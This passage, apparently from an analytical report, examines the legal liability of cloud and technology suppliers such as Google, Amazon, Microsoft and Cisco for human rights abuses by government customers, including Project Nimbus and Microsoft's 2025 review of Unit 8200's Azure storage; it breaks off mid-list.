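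On 28 August the Fourth Circuit reversed the award in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology, Incorporated* (2026) and ordered the trial court to dismiss the claims, because the Supreme Court had effectively overruled the test on which they rested. In a separate opinion, Judge Marvin Quattlebaum rejected the comparison with piracy, which he defined as robbery at sea. He wrote that if conspiracy to torture counted as piracy, any modern human rights violation would qualify. The dismissal was without prejudice, so the men can in principle sue again on another legal basis, but after 23 years filing deadlines would probably be a serious obstacle.

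Barrett suggested that victims lost little when the Court closed the statute to such claims, because judges were so unlikely to allow them anyway. *Al Shimari* is strong evidence against that, since a jury found for the victims and awarded damages.

### Twitter and the defence of ordinary service

Another Supreme Court decision, *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), is likely to be cited in any future American suit against a cloud company. An Islamic State gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub on New Year's Day 2017. The American relatives of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under a 2016 law that lets Americans sue anyone who aids and abets certain terrorist attacks by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". They said the companies had known for years that Islamic State recruited and raised money on their platforms, had done too little to remove the group,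 and had recommended its content to users who might like it.

The justices unanimously rejected the claim. They accepted that the companies knew in general terms who was using their services, but held that aiding and abetting under the law meant taking part in the wrong "consciously and culpably" to help it succeed, in words that Sotomayor quotes in her Cisco dissent. The companies had given Islamic State the same service as everyone else, and their recommendation software matched content with users regardless of what the content was. The companies had no special relationship with the group, and the relatives had shown no particular link between the platforms and the nightclub attack.

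The justices did not require the plaintiffs to prove a strict connection between the help and the attack. The weaker the evidence of a connection, the stronger the evidence had to be that the defendant deliberately took part, and vice versa. The justices also left open the possibility of liability when someone provides a routine service in an unusual way or sells a dangerous product to a terrorist group.

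*Taamneh* could be a good defence for a cloud company if an army unit had opened a standard account and used it like any other customer. Hosting intercepted calls on the same storage that a film studio rents closely resembles what Twitter did. The comparison weakens if the company negotiated the contract with the defence ministry, adapted the software and sent engineers to work with the unit, because it can then no longer say that it treated the unit like everyone else. Cisco's alleged library of Falun Gong signatures falls well outside the protection of *Taamneh*, because no other customer had a use for it.

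*Taamneh* also partly addresses the worry that a knowledge standard would make every electricity company an accomplice. It requires culpable participation, which protects suppliers of ordinary services even when they know something about their customers. The ruling interprets an American terrorism law, so it does not bind courts applying international or foreign law. But the justices drew on general principles of American tort law, and judges hearing claims under the law of individual US states may well borrow from the ruling.

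### What victims can still try

**State tort law.** The Cisco plaintiffs had also sued for assault, battery and false imprisonment under state law. After dismissing their other claims, Davila declined to hear these. The plaintiffs, now back in the Ninth Circuit, argue that the Alien Tort Statute itself gives federal courts jurisdiction over the state-law claims. They say the case fits the words of the 1789 law because they are foreigners, assault is a tort, and torture breaks international law, so no judge has to invent a cause of action.

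Cisco replies that the plaintiffs should have made this argument years ago, that the Constitution does not let federal courts hear such claims on this basis, and that the argument would bring back what the Supreme Court had just rejected. The parties filed their briefs on 2 September 2026, and the court had not ruled when the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part II* (2026) described the dispute that month. The post, whose author joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs, notes that Barrett said nothing about state law and reaffirmed that the statute confers jurisdiction. The statute's wording favors the plaintiffs, though the constitutional objection is serious. Victims of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 also depend on the statute for jurisdiction in a tort suit, as the *Brief for Amici Curiae Estate of Tamar Kedem Siman Tov* (2026) explains, so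 the outcome matters to people on more than one side of the arguments about Gaza.

If the plaintiffs lose, they may still be able to go to a state court, and new plaintiffs may not need the 1789 law. Federal courts can generally hear a foreigner's claim against an American company for more than $75,000, and such a claim can rest on the law of the country where the harm occurred. In June 2024 a federal jury in Florida, applying Colombian law, ordered the banana company Chiquita to pay $38.3 million to relatives of people murdered by a Colombian paramilitary group that Chiquita had financed.

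An ordinary tort suit looks like the best American route for victims of a supplier's customer, but it has several drawbacks. The judge must decide which country's law applies, and the law of the place where the abuse occurred may shield people who help its government. Filing deadlines are often short. Plaintiffs must also prove that the supplier's help was a substantial factor in their injury, which is difficult when the customer won't release its records. And a supplier sued over torture is formally accused of assisting a battery, a term that conveys little of what happened.

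The anti-terrorism law in *Taamneh* expressly covers accomplices, but only Americans can sue under it, and only over attacks by organisations that the US government has designated as terrorist. Few armed forces are on that list, though Iran's Revolutionary Guards are, so the law will seldom help victims sue a company that supplies an army.

The federal trafficking law lets foreigners sue and has a lower threshold. Victims of forced labour can sue anyone who knowingly benefits from taking part in a venture that the person should have known used forced labour. But in 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected a suit against Apple, Google's parent company, Microsoft, Dell and Tesla over children injured while mining cobalt in Congo. The court held that buying a metal through a long supply chain did not make the companies participants in a venture with the mine operators. A firm that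 ran the computer system for a network of labour camps would be far closer to the abuse. The law would not cover a firm whose software helped an army choose whom to kill or arrest, unless forced labour or trafficking was also involved.

Barrett's opinion leaves Congress free to create the claims that judges no longer can. Congress could let foreigners sue American companies that knowingly assist torture, and it could settle the dispute over whether knowledge is enough or purpose is required. Sotomayor observed that in *Sosa*, in 2004, the Court invited Congress to give guidance, and that Congress never amended the statute. Business groups that fought the suits in court would presumably oppose such a law too. Members of Congress who want to act against China might support a law aimed at Chinese surveillance, but they may be less willing to support a general rule that also covers sales to American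 allies.

**Foreign courts.** A company with offices abroad can face claims in several countries, as IBM did in Geneva, and an American ruling about the powers of Congress does not bind foreign judges. English courts have let villagers from Zambia and Nigeria sue British parent companies over pollution by their subsidiaries, and a similar argument might work against a parent that directs sales of surveillance systems. French investigators can demand documents that private plaintiffs cannot easily get, although the French surveillance cases show that investigations may take more than a decade. An American firm that keeps its contracts, engineers and data centres at home will be harder for foreign courts to reach.

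## Google, Amazon and Israel's Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. The contract is confidential, and no trial has tested the evidence about it. But journalists have obtained internal documents from Google and Israel's finance ministry, so outsiders know more about its terms than about those of most military cloud deals. According to these documents, the companies gave up the right to stop serving Israel, and Google's staff knew before the company signed that they would have little control over what the army did with the services.

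### What Israel bought

Google and Amazon split the $1.2 billion, according to Privacy International's *Big Tech’s bind with military and intelligence agencies*. In January 2021, three months before it won the bid, Google estimated internally that a data centre built for Israel could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, according to The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025). That figure included sales to the state, the financial sector and companies such as the drug maker Teva. Nimbus gave Google a way into a national market, and so a reason to accept terms it might otherwise have refused.

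Israel's agencies get storage, computing power and AI tools. Their data is stored on servers in Israel, but most of the AI processing still took place abroad in October 2025, according to Globes' *Amazon, Google communicate with Israeli gov't through secret code*. The Intercept reported in 2022 that Google's full range of AI products was available to state customers, including the defence ministry.

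Nimbus's customers come from all parts of the Israeli government. Israel's National Digital Agency describes it as a solution for the government "and defense establishment" (quoted in Abolitionist Law Center, *Submission to UN Special Rapporteur on the Situation of Palestine*, 2024). Google's internal papers list work for the defence ministry and for the Shin Bet, the domestic security agency. Other customers include Israel Aerospace Industries, a state-owned weapons maker, and the Israel Land Authority, whose work includes distributing land in the occupied West Bank. Albanese (2025), the UN's Special Rapporteur on the Palestinian territories, reports in *From economy of occupation to economy of genocide* that defence ministry spending largely pays for the contract. The ministry may not account for an equally large share of the use, but its share of the funding makes it hard to treat the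 military as an incidental customer.

### The terms

Google staff summarised the terms in two internal reports, one written before the bid and one after Google won. The Guardian later obtained finance ministry documents, including a finalised version of the contract, and investigated them with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. +972 Magazine's article, republished by The Wire, reported that Israel wrote special controls into the deal because it expected legal challenges over its use of the technology in the West Bank and Gaza.

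The government chooses which agencies use the services, so Google cannot, for example, sell to the health ministry and refuse the army. Google's January 2021 report noted that the company could not limit which services the government used or what data it moved to the cloud, and it named the defence ministry and the Shin Bet.

These agencies may use the services for anything that does not break the law that applies to them, which is Israeli law. The contract also falls under Israel's exclusive jurisdiction. If a military order that was valid under Israeli law let the army record every phone call in a West Bank town, the army would be complying with the contract even if Google's lawyers considered this a violation of the right to privacy under international law.

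Google has repeatedly said that its ordinary terms of service govern Nimbus. The Intercept (2024) reported that contract documents and an internal company email contradict this, and Israel's finance ministry has confirmed that the government has its own amended terms, which are secret. Google also points to its acceptable use policy, which forbids customers to violate other people's legal rights. Israel agreed to that policy, but it seems to offer Palestinians little protection. Google's later report treated the policy as a rule against things like sexual imagery and computer viruses, and rated the risk of a breach as fairly low because a government should not be posting harmful content. It also noted that if Google's terms conflicted with the government's requirements, the reading that favoured the customer would prevail.

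Globes, citing the Guardian, reports that the companies may not suspend the service or withdraw access even if Israel breaks the terms of use. Disputes go to arbitration, and a company that chooses to leave faces heavy penalties. When reporters asked a finance ministry lawyer in 2021 whether a company could end the service, he said the tender did not allow it. Google's later report noted that Israel could extend the contract for up to 23 years, with "limited ability for Google to walk away". This is the best documented of the terms, since Google's own staff, the ministry's lawyer and the leaked contract papers all support it.

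A government has good reasons to want such a rule, because political pressure on a foreign company could otherwise cut off the systems its hospitals or tax office rely on. Globes defends the Nimbus terms on these grounds and complains that Israel is vulnerable to arbitrary decisions by suppliers. But this argument does not explain why the parties didn't guarantee continuity for civilian agencies and leave the companies free to suspend service to military ones.

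### Payments in code

The contract also requires Google to tell Israel as early as possible about any legal scrutiny abroad, and to reject, appeal and resist other governments' requests for data. Google's staff warned that this could cause the company to breach foreign or international law.

Sometimes a court orders a company to hand over data and forbids it to tell the customer. The leaked papers describe a way around such secrecy, called the "winking mechanism". If an Italian court issued such an order for an Israeli agency's data, Amazon would comply and then transfer 3,900 shekels to Israel's finance ministry, because Italy's telephone code is 39 and zeros are added to make four digits. For an Irish order (code 353) the payment would be 3,530 shekels, and for an American one (code 1) it would be 1,000, or about $300. If the company cannot lawfully indicate the country even in this way,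 it must pay 100,000 shekels within 24 hours, so Israel would still learn that some foreign authority has its data.

The Guardian obtained a legal opinion that the mechanism circumvents American and European law. The opinion is probably right, because a secrecy order would be useless if a company could announce it by bank transfer. The mechanism would wrongly help a suspect state find out that prosecutors were investigating it, but this is not complicity in abuses such as bombings or arrests, because it would not help anyone carry them out.

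Israel's finance ministry called the claim that its suppliers break the law "false, irresponsible, and baseless". It said that the agreements are confidential and guarantee Israel's vital interests, and it declined to discuss their terms. Amazon's AWS said that it cannot see into its customers' work and has no processes for circumventing its confidentiality obligations on binding orders. AWS thus denied evading court orders but did not deny that the contract contains the coded-payment mechanism. Its statement could be true even if the contract does, because no such order may have arrived or the company's lawyers may have decided never to use the code. The evidence for the coded payments is narrower than for the ban on suspension, because it comes only from the leaked ministry papers, and Globes mentions no payment that either company has made.

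### What Google knew before it signed

In a January 2021 report, Google's cloud staff warned that the services could end up helping Israel violate human rights, and gave Israeli activity in the West Bank as an example. They expected Google to have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used its software. They recommended that the company obtain extra assurances before going ahead, but nobody outside Google has established whether it got any. The New York Times has published parts of the report.

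Google also hired a consultancy, Business for Social Responsibility, which advised it to withhold machine learning and AI from the Israeli military. The advice was fairly modest, since the army could still have rented servers and storage like any other ministry, without the products that translate, recognise faces or sort people into categories. But Google could not follow it and also sign a contract that let the government choose the services.

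According to the report, Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, was to approve the bid personally, with full understanding and acceptance of the risks. If he did, this could matter in a prosecution, because he would have known of the risks and been able to stop the sale. In 2021, however, he would have known only that abuse was possible.

Google also agreed to set up a team of Israeli employees with security clearances, who would receive information from the state that they could not share with Google. They would train with the security agencies and join drills for specific threats, which suggests that much of their work was to protect the system from attack. Google offered no other country such an arrangement at the time. Some of its employees may therefore know a good deal about the state's work, but the managers who decide on human rights questions cannot ask them about it.

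These are Google's documents. Amazon accepted the same kind of terms, but any written risk assessment it made has not become public.

Three international lawyers told The Intercept that Google's awareness of the risks could expose it to liability. Ioannis Kalpouzos of Harvard thought the report suggested "at least the awareness of the likelihood of violations". León Castellanos-Jankiewicz of the Asser Institute said a victim might have a case if Google knew or should have known that Israel was using the software in serious crimes. "Should have known" is a standard from civil negligence law, and it is easier to meet than the knowledge standard that criminal tribunals apply. He also thought a civil suit in the United States was more likely than a prosecution, but the Supreme Court's Cisco decision has since barred such claims under the Alien Tort Statute.

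### Google's public line

Google has long maintained that Nimbus is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified work, or at military work "relevant to weapons or intelligence services". The part about classified work may be literally true. According to Google's internal papers, Nimbus covers unclassified work from the defence ministry and the Shin Bet, and a separate contract code-named Natrolite covers classified work. Google did not answer when The Intercept asked about its part in Natrolite.

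The rest of the statement is harder to defend. A project whose customers include the defence ministry, the Shin Bet and a weapons manufacturer plainly serves the military, and unclassified work such as managing supplies and personnel helps an army fight. An army officer has also contradicted Google's account. *Amazon, Google & Microsoft fuel Israeli military aggression* (Abraham, 2024) reports that Racheli Dembinsky, the colonel who told the 2024 conference about the army's shortage of computing capacity, was the first to confirm publicly that the army was using civilian companies' cloud storage and AI in the Gaza war. Albanese adds that the speaker cited Microsoft, Google and Amazon and called the cloud a weapon in every sense of the word. Dembinsky was praising the companies, so she had little reason to invent their involvement.

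Some evidence supports Google's account. Globes reported in October 2025 that the army was far from moving its operations to Nimbus and still relied largely on Microsoft. None of the published papers links a particular Nimbus service to a particular air strike, arrest or interrogation. Google's account is misleading about who the customers are, but nobody has shown publicly which military tasks Nimbus performs.

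Google also had a public pledge that seemed to rule out such work. In 2018, after employees protested against its work for the Pentagon, it published AI Principles that included a promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. The promise was in force when Google signed the Nimbus contract, which did not let it prevent either use. Google removed the promise in February 2025. The contract stayed the same, but employees and investors lost a written commitment they could quote against the company. A few months later, the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet, cited the amended principles as a reason shareholders did not need an outside audit of how customers use its products.

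### The Special Rapporteur's case against suppliers

Albanese makes a much broader argument, covering arms makers, banks, builders and universities as well as technology firms. She is a UN Special Rapporteur, an independent expert whom the Human Rights Council appoints to investigate a subject, and her conclusions are not binding. Her report draws on more than 200 submissions, and the Council debated it on 3 July 2025 (Rodríguez Santillán, 2025, *HRC59*). According to the report, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon give Israel virtually government-wide access to their cloud and AI technology, and they stepped in when the army's internal cloud overloaded in October 2023.

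Albanese starts from an advisory opinion that the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, gave on 19 July 2024. The court found that Israel's continued presence in the occupied Palestinian territory is unlawful because it violates the Palestinians' right to self-determination and the ban on acquiring territory by force. Albanese infers that everything Israel does to run the territory, from issuing permits to imprisoning people, lacks lawful authority.

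This would change what due diligence can achieve. A company that serves a lawful administration can look for particular abuses and press the customer to end them, but if the whole administration is unlawful, no amount of care makes it acceptable to help run it. She concludes that companies have a prima facie responsibility to stay out or withdraw "totally and unconditionally". She adds that decades of reports, and now the courts, have put them on notice, so those that continue "may be found to have knowingly contributed" to annexation, apartheid, genocide and other violations. She does not claim that every sale is in itself a breach of the law, although under her account of the Guiding Principles a company that stays linked to an abuse will eventually be contributing to it.

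She also sets out a test from UN guidance on business in conflict zones. A company is directly linked to an abuse if the abuse is connected with its products but its own activities do not make the abuse more likely. It contributes if its activities increase the risk, and it causes the abuse if those activities would be enough on their own to bring it about. Under this test, Google and Amazon would not cause an unlawful air strike, but they would contribute to one if extra computing capacity let the army find more targets with less checking. Nobody outside knows whether Nimbus did this.

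The argument has several weak points. Advisory opinions are not binding, although Kalpouzos notes that lawyers generally regard them as authoritative. The court addressed the duties of states and the UN, and Albanese extends its reasoning to companies through the Guiding Principles, which are not binding either. The states' duty concerns dealings that help maintain the situation in the occupied territory. Nimbus serves an entire government, and much of what that government does, such as collecting taxes in Tel Aviv, has no direct connection with the territory.

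Her suggestion that suppliers might be complicit in the crime of aggression goes too far. The treaty of the International Criminal Court limits that crime to people in a position to control or direct a state's political or military action, and no cloud executive has such power over Israel. She also writes that tribunals accept "constructive knowledge", meaning what the helper ought to have known, but the Yugoslavia tribunal's judges in the Furundžija case required actual knowledge.

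Albanese urged companies to end all business connected with violations against Palestinians and pay reparations, and she asked prosecutors to investigate their executives. Israel's mission in Geneva called the report "legally unfounded, defamatory, and a clear abuse of her office", according to DigiBangla's *Corporate Complicity*, and the United States asked the UN Secretary-General to remove her. In July 2025 the US government sanctioned her, accusing her of "lawfare" against American and Israeli people. Other UN experts condemned the sanctions as an attack on the UN system, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported. She had sent her allegations to more than 45 of the companies and other organisations she named, and 18 replied. Lockheed Martin told Reuters that foreign military sales are transactions between governments, and other companies declined to comment.

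UN Watch, a group that often defends Israel at the UN, published *Legal Analysis of Francesca Albanese's June 2025 Report to Human Rights Council*, in which its legal adviser, Rovner, called Albanese antisemitic and saw her report's main purpose as isolating Israel. Her motives do not affect whether the advisory opinion supports her conclusions.

### What courts and UN bodies have found about Israel

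A supplier can be complicit in a crime only if the crime took place. Albanese treats genocide in Gaza as an established fact, but Israel denies it and the judges have not decided.

| Body | What it has found | What it has left open |
|---|---|---|
| International Court of Justice, advisory opinion, July 2024 | Israel's presence in the occupied territory is unlawful | Israel's conduct in Gaza in response to the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, which the opinion does not cover |
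| International Court of Justice, *South Africa v. Israel*, orders of January and May 2024 | Israel must take all measures within its power to prevent genocidal acts, and must halt operations in Rafah that could destroy the population's conditions of life | Whether Israel has committed genocide |
| International Criminal Court, arrest warrants, November 2024 | There are reasonable grounds to believe that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and former defence minister Yoav Gallant committed war crimes and crimes against humanity | Whether they are guilty; the warrants do not include genocide |
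| UN Commission of Inquiry, September 2025 | Israel has committed genocide in Gaza | Any individual's criminal guilt, since the commission is not a court |

In its January 2024 order, the court found that Palestinians in Gaza had a plausible right to protection from genocide and that there was a real risk of irreparable harm to that right. People often misread the order as finding that the accusation of genocide was itself plausible, but Joan Donoghue, the court's president at the time, later explained that the court had made no such finding.

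Prosecutors would not have to wait for these cases to finish before charging a supplier, because the court trying the supplier can decide for itself whether the customer committed a crime. Nor would they need to prove genocide. Frans van Anraat, who sold Iraq the chemical for its mustard gas, was acquitted of complicity in genocide but still went to prison for complicity in war crimes. For Google and Amazon, the decisions matter more as evidence of what managers could have known and when. In January 2021, reports by human rights groups and UN experts were already available. By the end of 2024, the International Criminal Court had also issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. Andreas Schüller of the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights told The Intercept that a company is more likely to be held liable if it ignores a growing risk of misuse.

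### Does giving up the right to stop make a supplier more responsible?

The ban on suspension is weak evidence of knowledge, because any government might ask for it and a company can agree to it without suspecting a crime. Google's internal report is better evidence, but its staff wrote that the services "could" be used for violations. Even on the Furundžija judges' broad view, a helper has to know that one of a number of crimes will probably be committed.

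A prosecutor might argue instead that Google arranged not to find out, which can itself count as knowledge. But limited visibility is normal for cloud providers, and AWS describes similar limits with all its customers. Google's staff also listed the limited visibility as a drawback of the deal, which suggests they did not seek it as protection.

A supplier's knowledge of abuses would be easiest to prove for the Israeli settlements in the West Bank. Article 49 of the Fourth Geneva Convention forbids an occupying power to move its own civilians into the territory it occupies, as the campaign group GICJ points out, and the treaty of the International Criminal Court makes this a war crime. Israel disputes that the settlements are illegal, but it builds them openly, so nobody would have to prove what a manager knew about secret interrogations or target lists. The Israel Land Authority, which distributes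 land in the West Bank, is a Nimbus customer. It is unclear whether the authority runs its West Bank allocations on Google's machines or only its email.

The ban matters more once a supplier learns of a crime. Most suppliers could then stop, which would limit their responsibility to what they had supplied in ignorance. Google and Amazon have promised to carry on, so they would be giving any further help knowingly. Their contract would not excuse them. Albanese cites the Zyklon B trial for the rule that a seller cannot escape liability by saying it was only fulfilling a contract.

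Google and Amazon gave up the power to cut off service in return for the contract. They might compare themselves with Joachim Drosihn, the gassing technician whom the Hamburg court acquitted because he apparently had no power over the deliveries, but Drosihn was an employee who never had such power. In practice, the companies can still cut off service, at least where it runs on their own machines abroad, though doing so would lead to arbitration and penalties.

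The ban strengthens the case for contribution under the Guiding Principles, which depends partly on how good the company's precautions were. Google did the early part of due diligence well. It identified the risk and hired outside advisers, who recommended a specific limit. But during the bidding, when a supplier usually has the most influence over a customer, Google accepted terms under which it could neither apply that limit nor monitor what followed. Castellanos-Jankiewicz said that this "flies against the whole idea of due diligence". The criticism seems fair, although weak precautions amount to contribution only if the service helped to cause harm.

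The ban on withdrawing adds much less in criminal law, because the prosecutor would still have to connect the service with a crime, and a promise not to leave does not do that. The promise might count as a small form of help if the army moved work to Nimbus because it knew the supplier could not withdraw. Reports that the army still relies mainly on Microsoft are evidence against that.

Microsoft has never signed terms like these, according to Globes, so they were not a condition of doing business with the Israeli military. In September 2025 it ended some services to one intelligence unit and kept the rest of its Israeli business. Google and Amazon could not lawfully do the same, because their contract does not let them drop one agency and keep serving the others. If they found that the army was using Nimbus to commit crimes, they would have to persuade Israel to change, continue supplying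 the army, or break the contract with the whole government.

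## Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

Microsoft lost the Nimbus tender, so it kept selling to Israel's defence ministry on its ordinary commercial terms, which let it cut off customers that break its rules. In September 2025 it ended some services to Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, after journalists reported that the unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers in Europe. According to Straight Arrow News' *Microsoft cuts off Israeli surveillance use of its tech*, no major American technology company was previously known to have restricted its services to the Israeli military during the Gaza war.

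Only four months earlier, Microsoft had announced that it could find nothing wrong.

### "No evidence to date"

The pressure on Microsoft began in early 2025, when the Associated Press and +972 Magazine published figures on the Israeli military's wartime use of its cloud and AI services. Microsoft employees raised concerns, and the company began an internal review and hired an outside firm to gather more facts.

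Microsoft (2025) announced in May that it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure, its cloud platform, or its AI products to target or harm people in Gaza, and no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms of service. The investigators had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. The Associated Press reported, in a story carried by Fortune, that Microsoft had not named the outside firm, released the firm's report, or directly answered several questions about how the military used the technology.

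Microsoft acknowledged that it cannot see what customers do with its software on their own machines, or what the Israeli government does with cloud services from other suppliers. It added that armies usually write their own surveillance software or get it from defence companies, and that it had supplied no such software. This was less reassuring than it sounded, because an army can run its own surveillance program on rented servers, with the cloud company supplying nearly everything except the program.

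A finding of no evidence means little if the investigators were unlikely to come across any. They could have learned from Microsoft's own documents that a translated message had led to an air strike only if an employee had known about the strike or a customer had mentioned it in an email.

### The call archive

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a much more specific allegation, that Unit 8200 had used Azure since 2022 to store recordings of millions of phone calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank (The Decoder, *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones*, 2026). Officers could replay and analyse the calls long afterwards. According to leaked Microsoft documents, servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, and servers in Ireland held a smaller amount. It was unclear whether all of this data belonged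 to Unit 8200.

A total of 11,500 terabytes is consistent with the journalists' account but cannot prove it. An hour of audio at 128 kilobits a second, a common rate for music files, takes up about 58 megabytes, so 11,500 terabytes could hold around 200 million hours, or more than 35 hours for every Palestinian in Gaza and the West Bank. The same space could instead hold about 6 million hours of drone video at 4 megabits a second.

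The arrangement reportedly began with a 2021 meeting at Microsoft's headquarters between its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Yossi Sariel, then the commander of Unit 8200. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?*, which retells the Guardian's account, reports that Nadella allegedly promised the unit a separate area within Azure, and that Microsoft's engineers had instructions not to name the unit. Microsoft replied that Nadella had not known what kind of data the unit meant to store. It also told the Guardian that the company had "no information" about this, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Media response*.

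If the meeting took place as described, people at the top of Microsoft knew the customer was an intelligence unit whose job is to intercept communications, and they could hardly have been surprised that it stored intercepted calls. But the published evidence doesn't show they knew it was storing the calls of an entire population.

The separate area also matters to Microsoft's legal position. In *Taamneh*, the US Supreme Court protected companies that gave a terrorist group the same service as everyone else, so Microsoft's description of its dealings with the ministry as a standard commercial relationship would help it under that ruling. But a supplier that builds a customised, segregated area for an intelligence unit, after its chief executive has met the commander, gives that customer special treatment.

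Three Unit 8200 sources told the Guardian that Azure had helped the military carry out air strikes on Gaza, Common Dreams reported. In the West Bank, the unit reportedly used the recordings to blackmail people, help detain them and justify killings after the fact, according to *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud*, signed by the digital rights group Access Now and other organisations.

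### What Microsoft switched off

On 15 August Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. The company said its standard terms prohibit storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians, so the dispute was about what the unit had done, not what the rules meant.

On 25 September, before Covington had finished its review, Microsoft told the ministry that it was disabling specified subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. It had found evidence that supported parts of the Guardian's report. Microsoft gave the ministry's representatives an opportunity to show that their use had complied with the terms, according to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. It has not disclosed their response.

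A cloud company can enforce its rules without reading a customer's files, as Microsoft did here. It had billing records, a detailed press report and a customer that could explain itself, and it treated these as enough to end a service without proving what the recordings contained. A criminal court would require much more, but a supplier doesn't have to meet that standard when deciding whether to keep selling.

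The cut-off probably did little for the people whose calls the unit had recorded. The Guardian later reported that the data appeared to have left the Netherlands soon after the August article, and that Unit 8200 planned to move it to Amazon's cloud. Access Now and the other signatories allege that Microsoft helped transfer it from Europe to Israel. Customers who leave a cloud company normally take their data with them, so helping with the move is not suspicious in itself. Such help would be much more serious if Microsoft's staff gave it after August, when they knew what the data allegedly contained and that the company was investigating it.

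### The departures at Microsoft Israel

The investigation continued into 2026. A team from Microsoft's global management went to Israel to examine the sales department that served the defence ministry, and questioned Alon Haimovich, the head of the Israeli branch. In early May Microsoft announced that he was leaving after four years. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that several managers in the branch's governance department had also left. According to the newspaper, the team had looked at the use of Microsoft's systems by units other than Unit 8200, and suspected that the branch had not been fully open with headquarters about how the ministry used them.

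Globes also reported that Microsoft France would run the branch temporarily, but company sources denied this to Ynet. Microsoft would not comment on either report and has never publicly connected Haimovich's departure with the investigation. The evidence for a connection therefore comes from unnamed sources cited by two Israeli newspapers, though the timing supports their reports. EFF, which praised Microsoft for going further than its competitors, objected that outsiders shouldn't have to infer the connection.

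The departures bear on whose knowledge counts. If the sales staff in Israel knew what Unit 8200 was storing and did not pass it on, headquarters can say that it was deceived. That would help the directors in Redmond, but not necessarily the company. It would also undermine Microsoft's first review, which had relied on interviews with employees. Those who knew most about the ministry's work were presumably in the Israeli branch, whose candour Microsoft later doubted. The Guardian reported that the second investigation examined whether Israeli employees felt divided loyalties between Microsoft and the military.

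### Comparing the two reviews

Microsoft closed the matter on 4 June 2026, when it published its summary of the investigation.

| | First review | Second review |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | Microsoft's lawyers, with an unnamed outside law firm | Covington & Burling under the direction of Microsoft's lawyers, with technical help from an unnamed consulting firm |
| The allegation | The military used Azure and AI to target or harm people in Gaza | A military unit used Azure to store calls from mass surveillance |
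| What they examined | Interviews with dozens of employees, and documents | Microsoft's own business data, but none of the ministry's content |
| What they found | No evidence of harm or of a breach of the terms | Evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services |
| What Microsoft published | A statement in May 2025 | A statement in September 2025 and a summary in June 2026 |

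Microsoft paid for both reviews and its lawyers directed them, so neither was as independent as a regulator's investigation would be. Companies can usually keep the full report of such a review confidential, because communications with their lawyers are privileged. Still, the second review's findings are more credible than the first's because they went against Microsoft's interests.

The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the first team asked about harm and the second about storage. A company can have no evidence that its product killed anyone and still have plenty of evidence that a customer used it heavily. But in May 2025 Microsoft had also said it knew of no breach of its terms, and the storage in the Netherlands was already in its records. Either nobody in the first review asked what an intelligence unit was keeping there, or the people who answered did not know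 or would not say. According to Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025), the organisation and others wrote to Microsoft that October with questions about the scope of the second review.

Covington's published findings contain little detail. In its summary, Microsoft confirms that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands, as well as AI services, and reports that the findings have not changed since September 2025. It gives no quantities or dates, does not name Unit 8200, and does not explicitly say that the ministry broke Microsoft's terms.

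### From a stored call to an air strike

Microsoft's own data can show more than which unit paid for what. Cloud companies usually charge for transcription by the length of the recording, so the bills could reveal how many hours of speech the unit had transcribed. Messages between engineers might explain what a custom system was for. But billing records alone cannot show whether the unit was transcribing the calls of suspected militants or of everyone in Gaza.

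Whether the calls guided air strikes is much harder to establish. A prosecutor would have to prove at least five things:

1. The unit stored a particular person's calls on Azure.
2. An analyst found those calls, perhaps using Microsoft's transcription or translation.
3. What the analyst learned helped the military choose a target.
4. The military struck that target.
5. The strike was a crime, for instance because the attackers knew that it would kill far too many civilians for its military value.

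Microsoft could help with the first of these, and its logs might help with part of the second. The military holds the evidence for the third and fourth, and a court would have to decide the fifth. Even if Covington had opened every recording, it would have learned whose calls the unit kept but not what commanders did with them.

Other evidence on the third point comes from Israeli intelligence officers. One told the Associated Press that Lavender, an AI system that scores people by how likely they are to be militants, used intercepted calls along with factors such as family connections. Six officers told +972 Magazine and Local Call in 2024 that the system had at one point flagged up to 37,000 Palestinians, and one of them said staff often spent about 20 seconds checking a target. The Israeli military says such systems only assist analysts and do not replace human decisions. None of this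 proves that Lavender used calls from the archive on Azure. The closest evidence of a link comes from the Guardian's sources, who said officers used the archive to prepare strikes. Microsoft's confirmation of the storage makes these sources more believable, since they were right about something the company had not known or not admitted, but they remain anonymous.

The West Bank allegations about blackmail and detention may be easier to turn into a legal case. Someone blackmailed with the contents of a phone call, for example, knows which call it was. The alleged use of recordings to justify killings afterwards is grave, but it is a poor basis for a charge of aiding and abetting, because help given after a crime does not assist it unless the killers were counting on that help beforehand.

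The surveillance is the easiest abuse to connect to Microsoft, because recording everyone's calls violates privacy whether or not a strike follows, and storing the recordings was part of the violation. Under the UN Guiding Principles, there is a good argument that Microsoft contributed to this abuse and was not merely linked to it, if the unit could not have kept so many calls on its own machines and Microsoft should have foreseen the use. In its summary, Microsoft mentions all three degrees of involvement when describing its general human rights programme, but does not say which one applies here.

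### Five promised changes

Covington also suggested improvements to Microsoft's procedures. In June 2026 Microsoft announced that it would adopt them along with ideas of its own, in five areas:

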